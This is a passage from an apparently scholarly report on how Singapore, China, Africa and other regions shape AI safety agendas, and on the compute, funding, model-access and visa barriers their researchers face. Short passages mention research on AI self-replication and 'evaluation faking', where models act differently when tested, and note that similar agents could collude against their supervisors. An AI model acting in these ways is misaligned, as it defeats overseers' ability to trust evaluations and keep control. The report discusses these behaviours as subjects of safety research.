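Pan Xudong of Fudan University in Shanghai, another listed contributor, has led experiments on whether AI systems can copy themselves without human help. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues cite this work among several studies suggesting that researchers can measure some of the abilities that loss of control would require, instead of only imagining scenarios. They add that such results don't show that current systems could escape human control altogether. The 2025 edition already had a section on assessing this risk, so Pan did not put it on the agenda, although his group may have changed how people study it.

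The Fudan group has also studied what it calls evaluation faking, in which a model changes its behaviour because it recognises a test. The 2026 text uses this term but begins its discussion with Apollo Research's tests of an Anthropic model. This Chinese work named a concern that Western laboratories shared and added further evidence for it.

Similar wording does not always mean that one document influenced another. The Consensus calls for safety research to keep pace with capabilities, which sounds like the AI-45° Law from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and the laboratory's Zhou Bowen sits on the 2026 steering committee. But the 2025 edition contained much the same phrase before he joined, and many people who had never heard of the law would agree with the idea.

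The emphasis on adoption may reflect the host's interests. Both editions present safety as a way to let people "embrace AI with confidence", and the companion report on agents responds to businesses that hesitate to use them. This emphasis would suit a government that wants companies to adopt AI, but it would equally suit the American companies that sell agents.

The priority on open-weight models is harder to interpret. Chinese companies lead in these models, and staff of Alibaba, Huawei, Ant Group and ByteDance are among the contributors, but nobody from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai is. Yet the text describes open-weight models as a growing source of misuse and as models that developers can't safeguard in the usual ways. Either the Chinese participants share this concern, or they had less influence over this part than their numbers suggest.

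Singapore and China have therefore contributed individual priorities, terms and evidence, but the basic structure came from elsewhere. Both editions take their layered-defence approach from the *International AI Safety Report*. In the terms Adan and colleagues use for evaluations, participants from Singapore and China clearly have content authority here, but there is weaker evidence that they have framework authority.

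### National nominees and independent writers

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, formally involves many more governments. Its advisory panel has nominees from 29 countries, as well as the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations. About half the countries are outside the West, including Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda.

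The panel of nominees "provided technical feedback only" on drafts. The writers, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had full discretion over the content and used the panel's comments where they thought it appropriate.

Of the 33 writers below Bengio, only Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, who also co-wrote the 2026 Singapore Consensus, works at an institution outside the West. Formal representation evidently does not always match control of the text. The report names no nominee from the United States, yet at least ten of the writers work at American institutions. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all nominated panel members, but none of the writers works at an African institution.

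The 24 senior advisers, who also advise rather than write, are slightly more varied. Two are at universities in Brazil and Chile and two are at Tsinghua, so this report includes Latin American academics, unlike the Singapore Consensus.

This arrangement makes sense. If nominees could change the text, a government could try to remove findings that embarrassed it, and dozens of governments might agree only on vague statements. But these risks don't explain why so few of the independent writers come from outside the West, since a chair could give writers full discretion and still recruit them in Nairobi, São Paulo and Delhi.

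The writers also decide what the document covers. In 2026 they narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and dropped bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered. Bengio, Clare and colleagues give practical reasons: frontier risks are highly uncertain, and a separate United Nations panel can assess broader concerns. But researchers who work on bias or water use lost a place in a document that others treat as a standard reference.

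India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote in a foreword that safety in the Global South is closely tied to inclusion and institutional readiness, and that fair access to computing power and data is essential. The contents page lists no section on such access, so a government can state a priority in a foreword without getting it onto the agenda.

### The African agenda and its borrowed categories

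The African agenda that Segun and colleagues published in August 2025 shows how the choice of categories can affect people who had no part in writing them. They call the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* the "gold standard" and adopt its three categories of risk, but put different risks in them. The comparison below uses the headings of the 2026 edition, which keeps all three categories.

| Kind of risk | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | African agenda |
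|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Criminal use of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | Surveillance, election interference, manipulation, foreign influence, military and terrorist use, fraud, abuse of women and girls |
| Malfunction | Unreliability, loss of control | Unreliability, bias |
| Systemic | Jobs, human autonomy | Jobs, emissions, water use, electronic waste |

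The two lists overlap on manipulation, crime, reliability and jobs, though the African examples are often more specific. Segun and colleagues fear that automation will remove the call-centre and outsourcing work that Kenya and Ghana have built up. They cite Ethiopia, where deepfakes and AI-generated hate speech worsened ethnic conflict during the Tigray war, and Ghana, where fraudsters use deepfakes to impersonate relatives in mobile-money scams. They also count discarded computer hardware as a safety problem, because much of the world's electronic waste ends up with informal recyclers who work without protection.

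The same phrase can mean different things in the two traditions. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues use "loss of control" to mean that AI systems operate outside human control with no clear way to regain it. Segun and colleagues use the phrase in a heading about military AI, where their main worries are armed groups that hijack weapons and private contractors that use AI without oversight. Someone who searched both documents for the phrase would overestimate how much they agree.

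The most original entry is foreign influence. Most accounts of malicious use cover what somebody might do with an AI system. Segun and colleagues also ask who owns the system and the data centre it runs on. Suppose a hospital in Lusaka uses a foreign model that never gives a dangerous answer. The hospital is still at risk if the model's home government can order the company to hand over patients' data or cut off the service, and no test of the model's answers would reveal that risk.

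This is a problem statement, so it counts as safety theory in the broad sense used here. It isn't yet a developed theory, because the paper doesn't work out how much dependence is dangerous or which arrangements would reduce it. Most of the paper is about policy. It proposes laws based on human rights, an African safety institute, public education, an early-warning system for disinformation and an annual African Union forum. The proposal closest to a technical research programme is its call for benchmarks in at least 25 African languages, to accompany the early-warning system.

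According to Okolo and Raji, the African Union's AI strategy of July 2024 sorts risks into environmental, system-level and structural risks, and risks to African values. The last group includes the erosion of local knowledge and cultural identity. Segun and colleagues discuss the strategy but organise their own account of risk around the international categories instead.

Hountondji might see this as writing for readers abroad. A kinder explanation is that shared headings make it easier for foreign officials to compare the African list with their own. Either way, the drawback of borrowing headings is that the source can change. The *International AI Safety Report* narrowed its scope in February 2026 and dropped bias and environmental effects, two of the headings that Segun and colleagues had used only six months before.

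This paper may have influenced the 2026 Singapore Consensus through Kasaon, who co-wrote the paper and was the only contributor to the Consensus from an African organisation. The Consensus has a line on multilingual benchmarks that resembles the African proposal, but it cites Deng and colleagues instead. None of its seven policy areas is about elections, foreign dependence or electronic waste. This is partly because the Consensus excludes policy research, and most of the African proposals are policies.

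Segun and colleagues write that diaspora experts, universities and civil society do much of the work on AI safety in Africa, while governments give it little attention. This may weaken Africa's position in documents that depend on national nominees, because a nominee whose government has no AI safety programme has less work to draw on. Regional bodies such as the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI offer another way to raise shared questions.

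### China's representative abroad

China addressed the problem of representation by creating a body largely for that purpose, the China AI Safety and Development Association. It opened in February 2025 at an event alongside the Paris AI summit, and presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that as of June 2025 its main function was to represent China in international discussions. It also advised the government, but showed few signs of testing advanced models itself, as the British and American institutes do.

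The association is a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and a research academy under the industry ministry. Several of these test models independently. Singer and colleagues suggest that the arrangement saves the government from choosing one institution as the winner. It also lets China join international discussions without imposing new safety rules on its companies.

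The idea of a national safety institute came from Britain and the United States, so the association's institutional form is adapted from theirs. However, it gives Chinese experts a recognised position from which to influence what other countries discuss. Singer and colleagues name Andrew Yao and Xue Lan among the association's leading figures, and by July 2026 both sat on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus. Half of the 14 other contributors from Chinese organisations work at Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory or the industry ministry's academy.

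The association is only part of the reason for this. Its leading members had strong international connections before it existed, and Xue was already on the Singapore committee two months after the association opened. They may owe their seats more to personal reputation than to the association. If a smaller country copied the model with people unknown abroad, its association would probably get fewer invitations.

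A body designed for diplomacy may be good at getting a country into international talks but produce little research for its delegates to present. China avoids this problem because its universities and laboratories already publish a great deal. A country with a handful of safety researchers might do better to fund their research first.

### From a place on the list to influence

Documents like these can show who took part, which words they used and which problems they prioritized, but they are much weaker evidence of who persuaded whom. The published text would be the same whether Zhang Wenxuan asked for multilingual benchmarks at the meeting in Singapore or a lead writer at Harvard added them beforehand and cited a well-known paper. Similarly, a listed contributor may have rewritten a whole section or attended for two days and said nothing.

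Earlier drafts would help distinguish these possibilities. The 2025 process began with a consultation draft from the planning committee. A historian could compare that draft and the written comments with the final text to see which priorities were added late and who had asked for them. Rejected suggestions would be just as informative. If African and Indian participants proposed ten priorities and the writers accepted one, their influence would look very different than if they had proposed only one and it was accepted.

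We also can't tell from a list whether funders followed it. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues hope their consensus will inform research funding, but funders may support the same topics anyway. Suppose grants for a listed topic rise by 40% the following year, while grants for similar unlisted topics rise by 35%. Most of the increase would then have happened without the list.

The problem is worse for priorities that came from Anthropic, OpenAI or the British institute, because these organisations can pay for the research themselves. Priorities introduced by participants from elsewhere would be a better test. If funding for multilingual safety benchmarks grows much faster after July 2026 than funding for comparable topics, and researchers in California and London start building these benchmarks, that will be reasonable evidence that a question raised partly in Singapore changed what the rest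 of the field works on.

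## Records of barriers in compute, money, model access and travel

Once a problem is on an agenda, somebody still has to pay for the research, run the experiments and get the results published. A region can have good ideas and be unable to do these things. The obstacles also depend on the kind of work, since a shortage of chips can end an experiment but wouldn't affect a proof.

### Computing power

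Researchers mostly run AI models on accelerators, chips that do many simple calculations at once. American export controls stop China from buying the most powerful accelerators from the American company Nvidia, and have reduced its sales there. *Доля Nvidia на китайском рынке ИИ-ускорителей рухнула до 34%* (2026), a Russian news report on figures from the research firm IDC, puts shipments of AI accelerators to China at 2.008 million in the first half of 2026. Nvidia supplied 678,000 of these, 44% fewer than a year earlier. Huawei supplied 572,000, and nine of the 11 Chinese chipmakers that IDC tracks shipped more than the year before.

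China is therefore short of the best chips but not of chips in general. Two million chips in six months is about 11,000 a day, and many safety experiments need fewer than ten. If a university group in Wuhan can't get any, it is more likely that companies have taken them than that China has too few. IDC's figures don't show who received the chips or how powerful they are.

Software is a less obvious obstacle. Much of the code that AI researchers publish assumes Nvidia chips, so a group with Huawei chips may have to adapt it and check that it still gives the same results. This could take weeks, but it only affects experiments.

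For a university in Uganda or Bangladesh, the main obstacle is price. Suppose that renting one accelerator costs $2.50 an hour and a doctoral student receives $400 a month. Real figures vary a great deal, but the calculation is the same. An experiment that takes *h* hours at *r* dollars an hour costs *hr*/*s* months of a monthly stipend of *s* dollars.

| Experiment | Chip-hours | Cost | Months of stipend |
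|---|---|---|---|
| Find a model's signal of harm in 20 languages | 1 | $2.50 | Under 0.01 |
| Fine-tune a small model 60 times and test each copy | 480 | $1,200 | 3 |
| Train a small model from scratch | 12,500 | $31,250 | 78 |

The experiment that needs the least compute resembles the one from Abu Dhabi, which used 64 example requests per language. The model only has to read 1,280 requests, which should take one chip well under an hour.

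The fine-tuning experiment resembles the Peking group's work on elasticity. Combining each of four amounts of good examples with each of five amounts of bad ones, and repeating each combination three times, takes 60 runs. If each run needs three hours of training and one of testing, the total is 240 hours, and failed attempts could easily double it.

The experiment that needs the most compute would train a one-billion-parameter model on three trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or 1.8 × 10²² operations in total. A single chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would take 12,500 hours.

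Few students pay for experiments themselves, but a stipend gives a rough idea of what their department can afford. The fine-tuning experiment would cost about ten days of a student's stipend at a university that pays $3,500 a month, compared with three months of the smaller stipend. Training the small model would cost about nine months of the larger stipend or six and a half years of the smaller one.

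A poor department can probably afford to study how a finished model behaves, but not how dangerous behaviour forms during pre-training, unless someone else publishes copies of a model saved partway through pre-training. The Peking group used such copies of TinyLlama, and wealthy laboratories could cheaply help theorists elsewhere by publishing more of them.

Sharing a computer also reduces the cost per student. A computer that can run a 70-billion-parameter model costs an estimated $4,500 to $9,000, or 11 to 22 months of the assumed stipend. If ten students share it for three years, each pays $12.50 to $25 a month, plus electricity. However, the computer may not be able to fine-tune the model, because fine-tuning usually needs much more memory than running it.

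### Money

The classification that found 2,328 safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences also recorded which safety funders their authors thanked. Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, appears in 120 papers. The Long-Term Future Fund comes next with 10, then the Future of Life Institute with 8. A researcher whose topic doesn't interest Open Philanthropy has few other specialist donors to try.

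Yet those 120 papers are only about 5% of the safety papers. The share of safety papers with links to specialist organisations or funders of any kind has also fallen, from five of nine in 2019 to 150 of 954 (16%) in 2026. Universities, governments and companies presumably pay for most of the rest. Philanthropic money for safety is very concentrated, but safety research as a whole doesn't depend on it.

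How much this matters depends on what other funding a researcher can get. A researcher in Singapore or Beijing can apply to her university or government and may never need an American donor, while one in Lusaka may have no other source of money for a project on AI safety.

These counts don't show how large the grants were or which countries received them, so Open Philanthropy could have supported many African and Asian researchers or hardly any. The search also used a prepared list of funders, so it would have missed any Asian or Gulf foundation not on it.

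Theory needs funding as well as experiments, because theorists need a salary even while their work produces no results. Vapnik and Chervonenkis's central result took nearly four years. At the assumed stipend of $400 a month, supporting a student for four years would cost $19,200, less than training one small model from scratch. At $3,500 a month, the same sum would last five and a half months.

The difference in stipends is an argument for funding theory in poorer countries. A donor with $1 million could pay for about 208 years of doctoral work at the lower stipend, or about 24 at the higher one. Even if students in the poorer country were only a quarter as productive, the donor would still get about twice as much theory. The comparison leaves out supervisors, who are scarce in many poorer countries, and students who leave the country. Only 10% of sampled NeurIPS 2025 authors with first degrees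 from India still work there, according to Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race*.

Short grants would provide little of this benefit. A researcher with one year of funding has good reason to translate a test set, which she can certainly finish, rather than try to prove a theorem that might take three years or turn out to be false.

### Access to closed models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model without some of Fable's safeguards, mostly to vetted organisations. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic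 shut both models down for everyone.

Anthropic believed the government was concerned that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Martin (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* that the company's own tests had found only minor, known vulnerabilities. American export controls had previously applied mainly to chips and other hardware. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in its briefing *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

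Access returned in stages. Fortune (2026) reported that by 27 June the Commerce Department had agreed to let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". The department withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after the order, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic then restored Fable 5 worldwide, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

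The order applied to all foreign nationals, Western or not, so it treated a Briton in London the same as a Singaporean or a Kenyan. It went by nationality rather than location, so it covered a Nigerian doctoral student at Berkeley but not an American working in Nairobi. The shutdown cut off Americans too, because Anthropic couldn't sort its customers by nationality.

Eighteen days is a short interruption for research that takes months, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. The lasting damage is to foreign researchers' confidence that they will keep access. If, for example, a researcher had a 5% chance each month of losing access to the closed model she was studying, a six-month project would have a 74% chance of finishing without interruption (0.95⁶), and a one-year project would have a 54% chance. If the developer changed the model during an interruption, she might have to restart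 any comparison she was in the middle of.

She could reduce this risk by saving every reply and designing experiments she can repeat on an open-weight model, but neither precaution helps if she is studying a property that only the closed model has.

Staged releases, in which a developer gives a model to selected testers before or instead of the public, are probably a more lasting obstacle than bans. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. In June, President Trump had signed an order letting the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before their public release. A developer or government that needs trusted testers quickly will tend to choose organisations it already knows, and few of these are in Africa or Latin America.

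Selected testers may also be able to do experiments that paying customers can't. Greenberg Traurig notes that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Suppose Fable gives useful answers to 5% of dangerous requests in Hausa. The model may lack the knowledge or fail to understand the language, or the safeguards may be working well. If Mythos gives useful answers to 80% of the same requests, the safeguards explain most of Fable's low rate, but if it does so for only 6%, they explain very little. A researcher in Kano who can only use Fable can't make this comparison.

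She could remove the safeguards from an open-weight model herself and make the same comparison, but she would probably be relying on a Chinese developer instead of an American one.

### Chinese export controls

China has also tightened its rules on leaving the country. InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026), a Greek news report, describes rules that let the authorities impose exit bans lasting months or years on Chinese citizens who breach export controls in ways that threaten China's industrial or technological security.

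For safety researchers abroad, much depends on whether officials come to treat publishing a model's weights as an export. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, so there was no general halt to publication in the weeks after InfoCom's report of 1 October. But the threat of a personal travel ban could make engineers more cautious about publishing details of how they trained a model, which theorists often need.

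If China did stop new releases, researchers could keep the models they had already downloaded. But unless developers in other countries released comparable models, researchers whose best model was four months behind the frontier when the releases stopped would be 16 months behind a year later. That lag would hardly affect a study of why refusals fail in Amharic, because older models fail in the same way, but it would be a serious problem for anyone studying new abilities.

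Formal theory would be almost unaffected, although the travel rules could make it harder for some Chinese theorists to discuss their work abroad.

### The NeurIPS sanctions dispute

Publication matters to theorists and experimenters alike. In March 2026 the NeurIPS conference briefly appeared to exclude many Chinese organisations.

The foundation that runs NeurIPS is based in California and must follow American sanctions law. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* explains that on 23 March the foundation published a handbook that linked to a government search tool covering more organisations than the law required it to exclude. The Wire China reported that the wider restrictions would have excluded companies such as Huawei and SenseTime, and anyone who wrote papers with them.

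Chinese organisations responded within days. On 25 March the China Computer Federation urged researchers not to submit papers to NeurIPS or review for it, and threatened to remove it from its list of recommended conferences. According to the Chinese state-media report *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy* (Global Times), an association of automation researchers called for a boycott the next day. On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) stopped accepting applications for funding to attend the conference. It also refused to count NeurIPS 2026 papers as representative work in its evaluations.

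The journalist Baptista reports that soon after CAST's announcement, the organisers said they had published the wider restrictions by mistake. NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers, apologised and changed the link.

Chinese researchers seem to have bargaining power because of their numbers. In a study that InfoCom describes, 41% of the sampled authors from NeurIPS 2025 worked in China. A boycott by all Chinese researchers could have deprived the conference of about two-fifths of its authors and a great many reviewers. A boycott by a country with 0.2% of the authors would have removed about 50 people out of more than 25,000, and the organisers might not have noticed.

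But pressure also came from outside China. Tan Zhi Xuan, who is based in Singapore and co-wrote *Beyond Preferences*, announced on 26 March that she would not review for NeurIPS that year. The organisers say they never meant to go beyond the law, so they might have corrected the mistake anyway. The boycott probably made them act faster, but we can't tell from its timing that they would have kept the wider ban without it.

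The boycott by Chinese researchers got a mistake corrected but did not remove the sanctions rule, because the organisers had no power to change US law. NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* still excludes anyone the conference reasonably believes to represent or be affiliated with a body on the US list of "Specially Designated Nationals". US law treats peer review and publishing as services, which the conference may not provide to people or organisations on that list.

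Governments can make exceptions to sanctions. According to The Transmitter, in 2004 the US Treasury reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get permission to edit papers from embargoed countries, including Iran, Cuba and Sudan. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor at King's College London, suggested that NeurIPS could at least have told researchers whether it had asked for exemptions for sanctioned institutions. A research community too small to threaten the conference with a damaging boycott could still press the organisers to request exemptions.

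A theorist excluded from conferences can still post a proof online, as the Kanpur group did with its primality test, but someone proposing a new definition of harm needs a respected conference more.

### After the apology

CAST kept its measures in place after the apology. A Chinese scientist who had helped run the review process in earlier years told The Wire China that many of his colleagues had decided not to submit. They feared that submitting would seem "politically incorrect" and damage their careers, so the obstacle for them was now pressure at home. National scientific bodies also asked the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how to make them more competitive.

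NeurIPS scheduled its main 2026 meeting for Sydney from 6 to 12 December, with smaller ones in Atlanta and Paris. Comparing accepted papers would measure the boycott's effect better than attendance alone, because visas and travel costs also affect attendance. If China's share of accepted papers fell at NeurIPS between 2025 and 2026 but stayed level at other leading conferences, the boycott would be the most likely explanation.

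Submissions to another conference are some evidence that Chinese researchers don't always follow official rankings. 雷峰网's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, a Chinese report on the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, says the China Computer Federation had downgraded the conference from its A list to its B list. Chinese researchers still submitted more than 4,000 papers to the 2026 meeting, over 60% of the total. But a lower grade only makes a paper less valuable to a career, whereas CAST gives no credit at all for NeurIPS 2026 papers in its own evaluations, and researchers also worried about looking disloyal.

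The dispute came when Chinese and American researchers were already working together less. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications and told The Wire China that AI partnerships between the two countries had peaked in 2019. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, said people worried even about giving talks at Chinese universities. Less contact could hold back safety theory by making it harder for researchers to argue over unfinished ideas. It also removes one way to use closed American models, which is to work with someone who already has access.

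### Visas, fees and English

An Bo, a vice-chair of the programme committee for the 2026 IJCAI meeting in Bremen, told 雷峰网 that few Chinese researchers came, largely because strict officials at the German consulate in Guangzhou had refused many of them visas. Neither he nor the organisers gave a number. Before the meeting, 669 people from China had registered, slightly more than the 667 from Germany. The conference had accepted 541 Chinese papers, fewer than the number of Chinese registrants, so any large loss must have happened between registration and arrival.

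The application process also favours people who have travelled before. NeurIPS's *Visa Information 2026* advises some applicants for Australian visas to include evidence of earlier foreign travel and attendance at similar events. A student from Malawi who has never left the country will have neither, and an early refusal can make later ones more likely by keeping the student from building that record.

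NeurIPS recommends that people apply for an Australian visa at least six to eight weeks before travelling. It warns that workshop authors who wait for acceptance before applying will very probably not get a decision in time. This particularly affects new ideas, because researchers often present unfinished work at workshops. Workshop authors can instead pay for registration and start the visa application before they know whether their paper has been accepted. NeurIPS offers a later cancellation deadline to those who apply early, but they still need the money in advance.

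Holding NeurIPS in three countries should help people who can get a visa for only one of them, but the conference guarantees only one place per accepted paper and can't promise the author's preferred city. If a city fills up, the organisers assign places partly at random, taking need and preference into account, and allow no changes afterwards. A researcher who can enter Australia but not the United States therefore depends on the organisers recognising her need.

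NeurIPS (2026) offers some applicants financial assistance that covers registration and hotel rooms, but not flights, local transport or meals. It planned to announce its decisions on 14 October, which leaves 53 days to get a visa before the Sydney meeting.

If flights from Kampala to Sydney cost $1,500 and the visa, meals and local transport another $500, the trip would cost $2,000 even with free registration and a free room. That is five months of the assumed $400 monthly stipend, and more than the cost of the 60-run fine-tuning experiment. Virtual attendance avoids most of this expense, but it works poorly for a theorist who needs a long conversation to persuade a stranger that a new problem is worth studying.

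Submission fees are smaller, but they can burden small departments. IJCAI charges $100 for each additional paper when an author appears on more than one submission. A department whose only professor co-writes one paper with each of five students would owe $400, or one month of a student's stipend. A large department could spread the same papers among five professors and pay nothing.

The effect of the English-language barrier is harder to measure. IJCAI accepted 13.3% of Chinese submissions, compared with 32.8% of Austrian ones and 22.4% of those from France, Italy and the Netherlands. Poor English might explain part of the gap, although most people in those European countries are not native English speakers either. China's large number of submissions may also include more weak papers. 雷峰网 reports that the programme chair warned against reading much into the differences, because one or two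 papers can change the rate considerably for a country with few submissions.

The language barrier probably affects some kinds of theory much more than others. A reader can follow much of a proof from its symbols, and a table of refusal rates needs little explanation, but an argument that foreign control of a hospital's AI system is a safety problem depends almost entirely on its prose. Translation software and language models now make it much easier to write correct English, but they may replace an unfamiliar concept with a familiar one, for instance by translating the Chinese *anquan* simply as "safety".

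### Which barriers matter most

Different barriers limit different kinds of research. Free chips and access to every closed model would hardly change the proofs of a theorist in Dhaka, but five years of salary could let her attempt a much harder problem. A salary alone would not let a researcher in the same city study a new closed model that is available only to selected testers.

For a region with few resources, the approximate order is:

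| Rank | Formal theory | Work on frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Money for several years of salary | Access to closed models |
| 2 | Publication, travel and English | Computing power |
| 3 | Computing power | Money for salaries |
| 4 | Access to closed models | Publication, travel and English |

This is a judgement, since nobody has tested the effect of removing one barrier in a region while the others remain. The two positions of model access seem the most certain.

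Model access matters most for work on frontier models because money can't always buy it. A $1 million grant would pay for 400,000 chip-hours at $2.50 an hour, but it would not have given a Kenyan researcher access to Fable 5 in mid-June 2026.

The biggest barriers are different elsewhere. Singapore can pay for salaries, chips and flights, so its main remaining obstacle is probably access to closed models. China has capable models of its own, so access to American ones matters less. Its researchers are more likely to face limits on the best chips and political pressure over where they publish.

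Much of the theory from outside the main centres falls between these two kinds of work because it explains experiments on open-weight models, as the studies of elasticity and of refusals in different languages do. Model access matters little for this work as long as companies keep releasing weights. In a poor country, the main obstacle is money for salaries and for a few hundred hours on a rented chip.

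## Reports from regional research programmes

Theorists need salaries, but someone also has to select them and find colleagues who can spot flaws in their arguments. Small organisations in Africa and Asia have been trying to do this in recent years, mostly with foreign money. Nearly all the evidence about these organisations comes from their own announcements and appeals to donors, where they have good reason to emphasise success.

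### Nairobi and Cape Town

ILINA, the Kenyan organisation where Grace Chege works, started a seminar and a fellowship in about 2022. In a call for applicants, ILINA Program (2024) offered undergraduates and recent graduates from across Africa a 12-week seminar, in Nairobi or online. Fellows would then spend about three months working with a mentor on a research project in AI governance, technical alignment, pandemics or animal welfare, and would be paid $3,500 each.

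The project required at least 20 hours a week, or about 240 hours in total, which equals six weeks of full-time work. A good student can write a policy paper or run a small experiment in that time, but new theory usually takes longer.

ILINA later tried to pay fellows more. *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, its appeal on the crowdfunding site Manifund, proposed $12,000 per fellow plus travel, to match similar fellowships elsewhere. ILINA still had $79,950 to raise, which would cover six stipends and some flights.

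The accepted topics in ILINA Program's *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* mostly concern governance and catastrophic risk, such as how existing legal standards could help prevent an AI catastrophe. These topics largely match the international field's agenda, but two need knowledge of the Global South: how to make governments there more concerned about existential risk, and what those governments and their citizens could do to steer AI development.

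AI Safety South Africa, in Cape Town, does more technical work. According to Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, the organisation had received $117,000 from Open Philanthropy for general costs and $134,000 from the British safety institute to study evaluation methods. It had also run two introductory courses with more than 100 participants each.

A fellowship in Africa on cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems and people can work together and how groups of AI systems go wrong, ran from January to April 2026. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity, funded it and provided research direction. The foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* reports that the programme accepted about one applicant in 100. The ten fellows came from South Africa, Sudan, China, India, Brazil, Singapore, the United States and Switzerland.

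The programme budgeted $20,500 per fellow. Stipends made up 46% of this, or about $9,400 for three months. Computing made up only 2%, or $410, although a cloud company also donated some. Another 8%, or $1,640, was for fiscal sponsorship, in which a registered organisation receives and manages money for a group. This was four times the computing budget.

### Theory at the Cape Town fellowship

Two of the fellows, Oscar Duys and Joseph Low, built a tool to explore whether AI agents can represent people's views faithfully in a group discussion. Omer Abead designed a benchmark to test whether agents know when to share private information. Akash Kundu's project, the closest to formal theory, was on similarity-based cooperative equilibria, which are stable arrangements in which agents cooperate because they can tell that they are alike.

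Suppose two agents each choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Both get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each agent gets more points by cheating, whatever the other does, so both cheat and get 1 point each.

Now suppose each agent follows a rule to cooperate with agents that follow the same rule and cheat all others, and each receives a signal of whether the other follows it. An agent that switches to always cheating gets 5 points if the other agent doesn't notice and 1 point if it does. If the chance of noticing is *q*, switching earns 5 − 4*q* points on average. Cooperating earns 3 points, so neither agent has a reason to switch if *q* is at least 1/2.

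The result matters for safety because companies may soon have many similar agents negotiating with each other. But the same reasoning could help copies of a model collude against the people supervising them.

Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, one of the mentors, had helped to develop the idea before the fellowship began. Kundu's project therefore brought formal theory to Cape Town, but the concept came from elsewhere.

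### Other African and Southeast Asian groups

Some groups have far less money. Manifund's *AI Safety East Africa* describes courses for 40 people from six countries, 22 of whom finished. Several participants proposed promising research projects, but the organisation lacked the staff and money to help them continue, and its volunteers risked burning out. It asked donors for small research grants to clear the backlog of projects.

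AI Safety Diliman, at the University of the Philippines, is newer still. Its *Intro to AI Safety Talk* mentions support from Kairos, a non-profit that helps start such groups, and a planned fellowship for people early in their careers. One of its speakers had worked for an AI safety camp in Singapore for students from across Southeast Asia. The group's fiscal sponsor is the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative in California, which also handles money for ILINA in Nairobi.

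The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security has government money instead. The University of Cape Town and the Global Center on AI Governance run it with grants from Canada's development research centre and the British foreign ministry. The UCT AI Initiative's *Impact & Outcomes* lists at least six publications, training for at least 20 researchers and influence on policy in at least two countries, though these appear to be targets rather than results.

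One of the hub's projects could produce theory. The Global Center on AI Governance's *GCG Annual Report* (2026) describes meetings with community organisations to classify the harms that AI does to women and girls. The categories would come from people who have experienced or dealt with these harms, so both the question and the concepts would be local. Developers anywhere could use the classification if it helped explain the harms as well as list them, for example by showing that the same design fault produces both stalking and false accusations.

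### The network launched in New Delhi

The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI tries to connect existing organisations. It launched on 20 February 2026, during the India AI Impact Summit. The five founders are Digital Futures Lab in India, the Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, the Global Center on AI Governance, the Brazilian institute ITS Rio and the International Innovation Corps programme. The network has 15 members, including the Chile-based group Derechos Digitales and Masakhane, which works on African languages.

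Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026), a summary and transcript of the launch, sets out five projects for the first year:

- Benchmarks for AI in several languages.
- A classification of gender-related harms, to support a database of incidents.
- Guidelines for governments that buy AI systems.
- Better evaluation methods, which ITS Rio will help to develop by studying effects on jobs.
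- Tests of whether AI systems for health information meet the needs of doctors and other health workers.

The network's work is mostly evaluation and policy. It describes itself as led by civil society, but Abhishek Singh of the Indian government's AI programme said he and his team had discussed the idea with its founder, Urvashi Aneja, months earlier, and he promised continued support. One member, the Cognizant AI Lab, belongs to a technology company that deploys AI for clients. These connections could help the network get its findings used, but could also make it harder to publish a damaging evaluation of an Indian government system or a Cognizant product.

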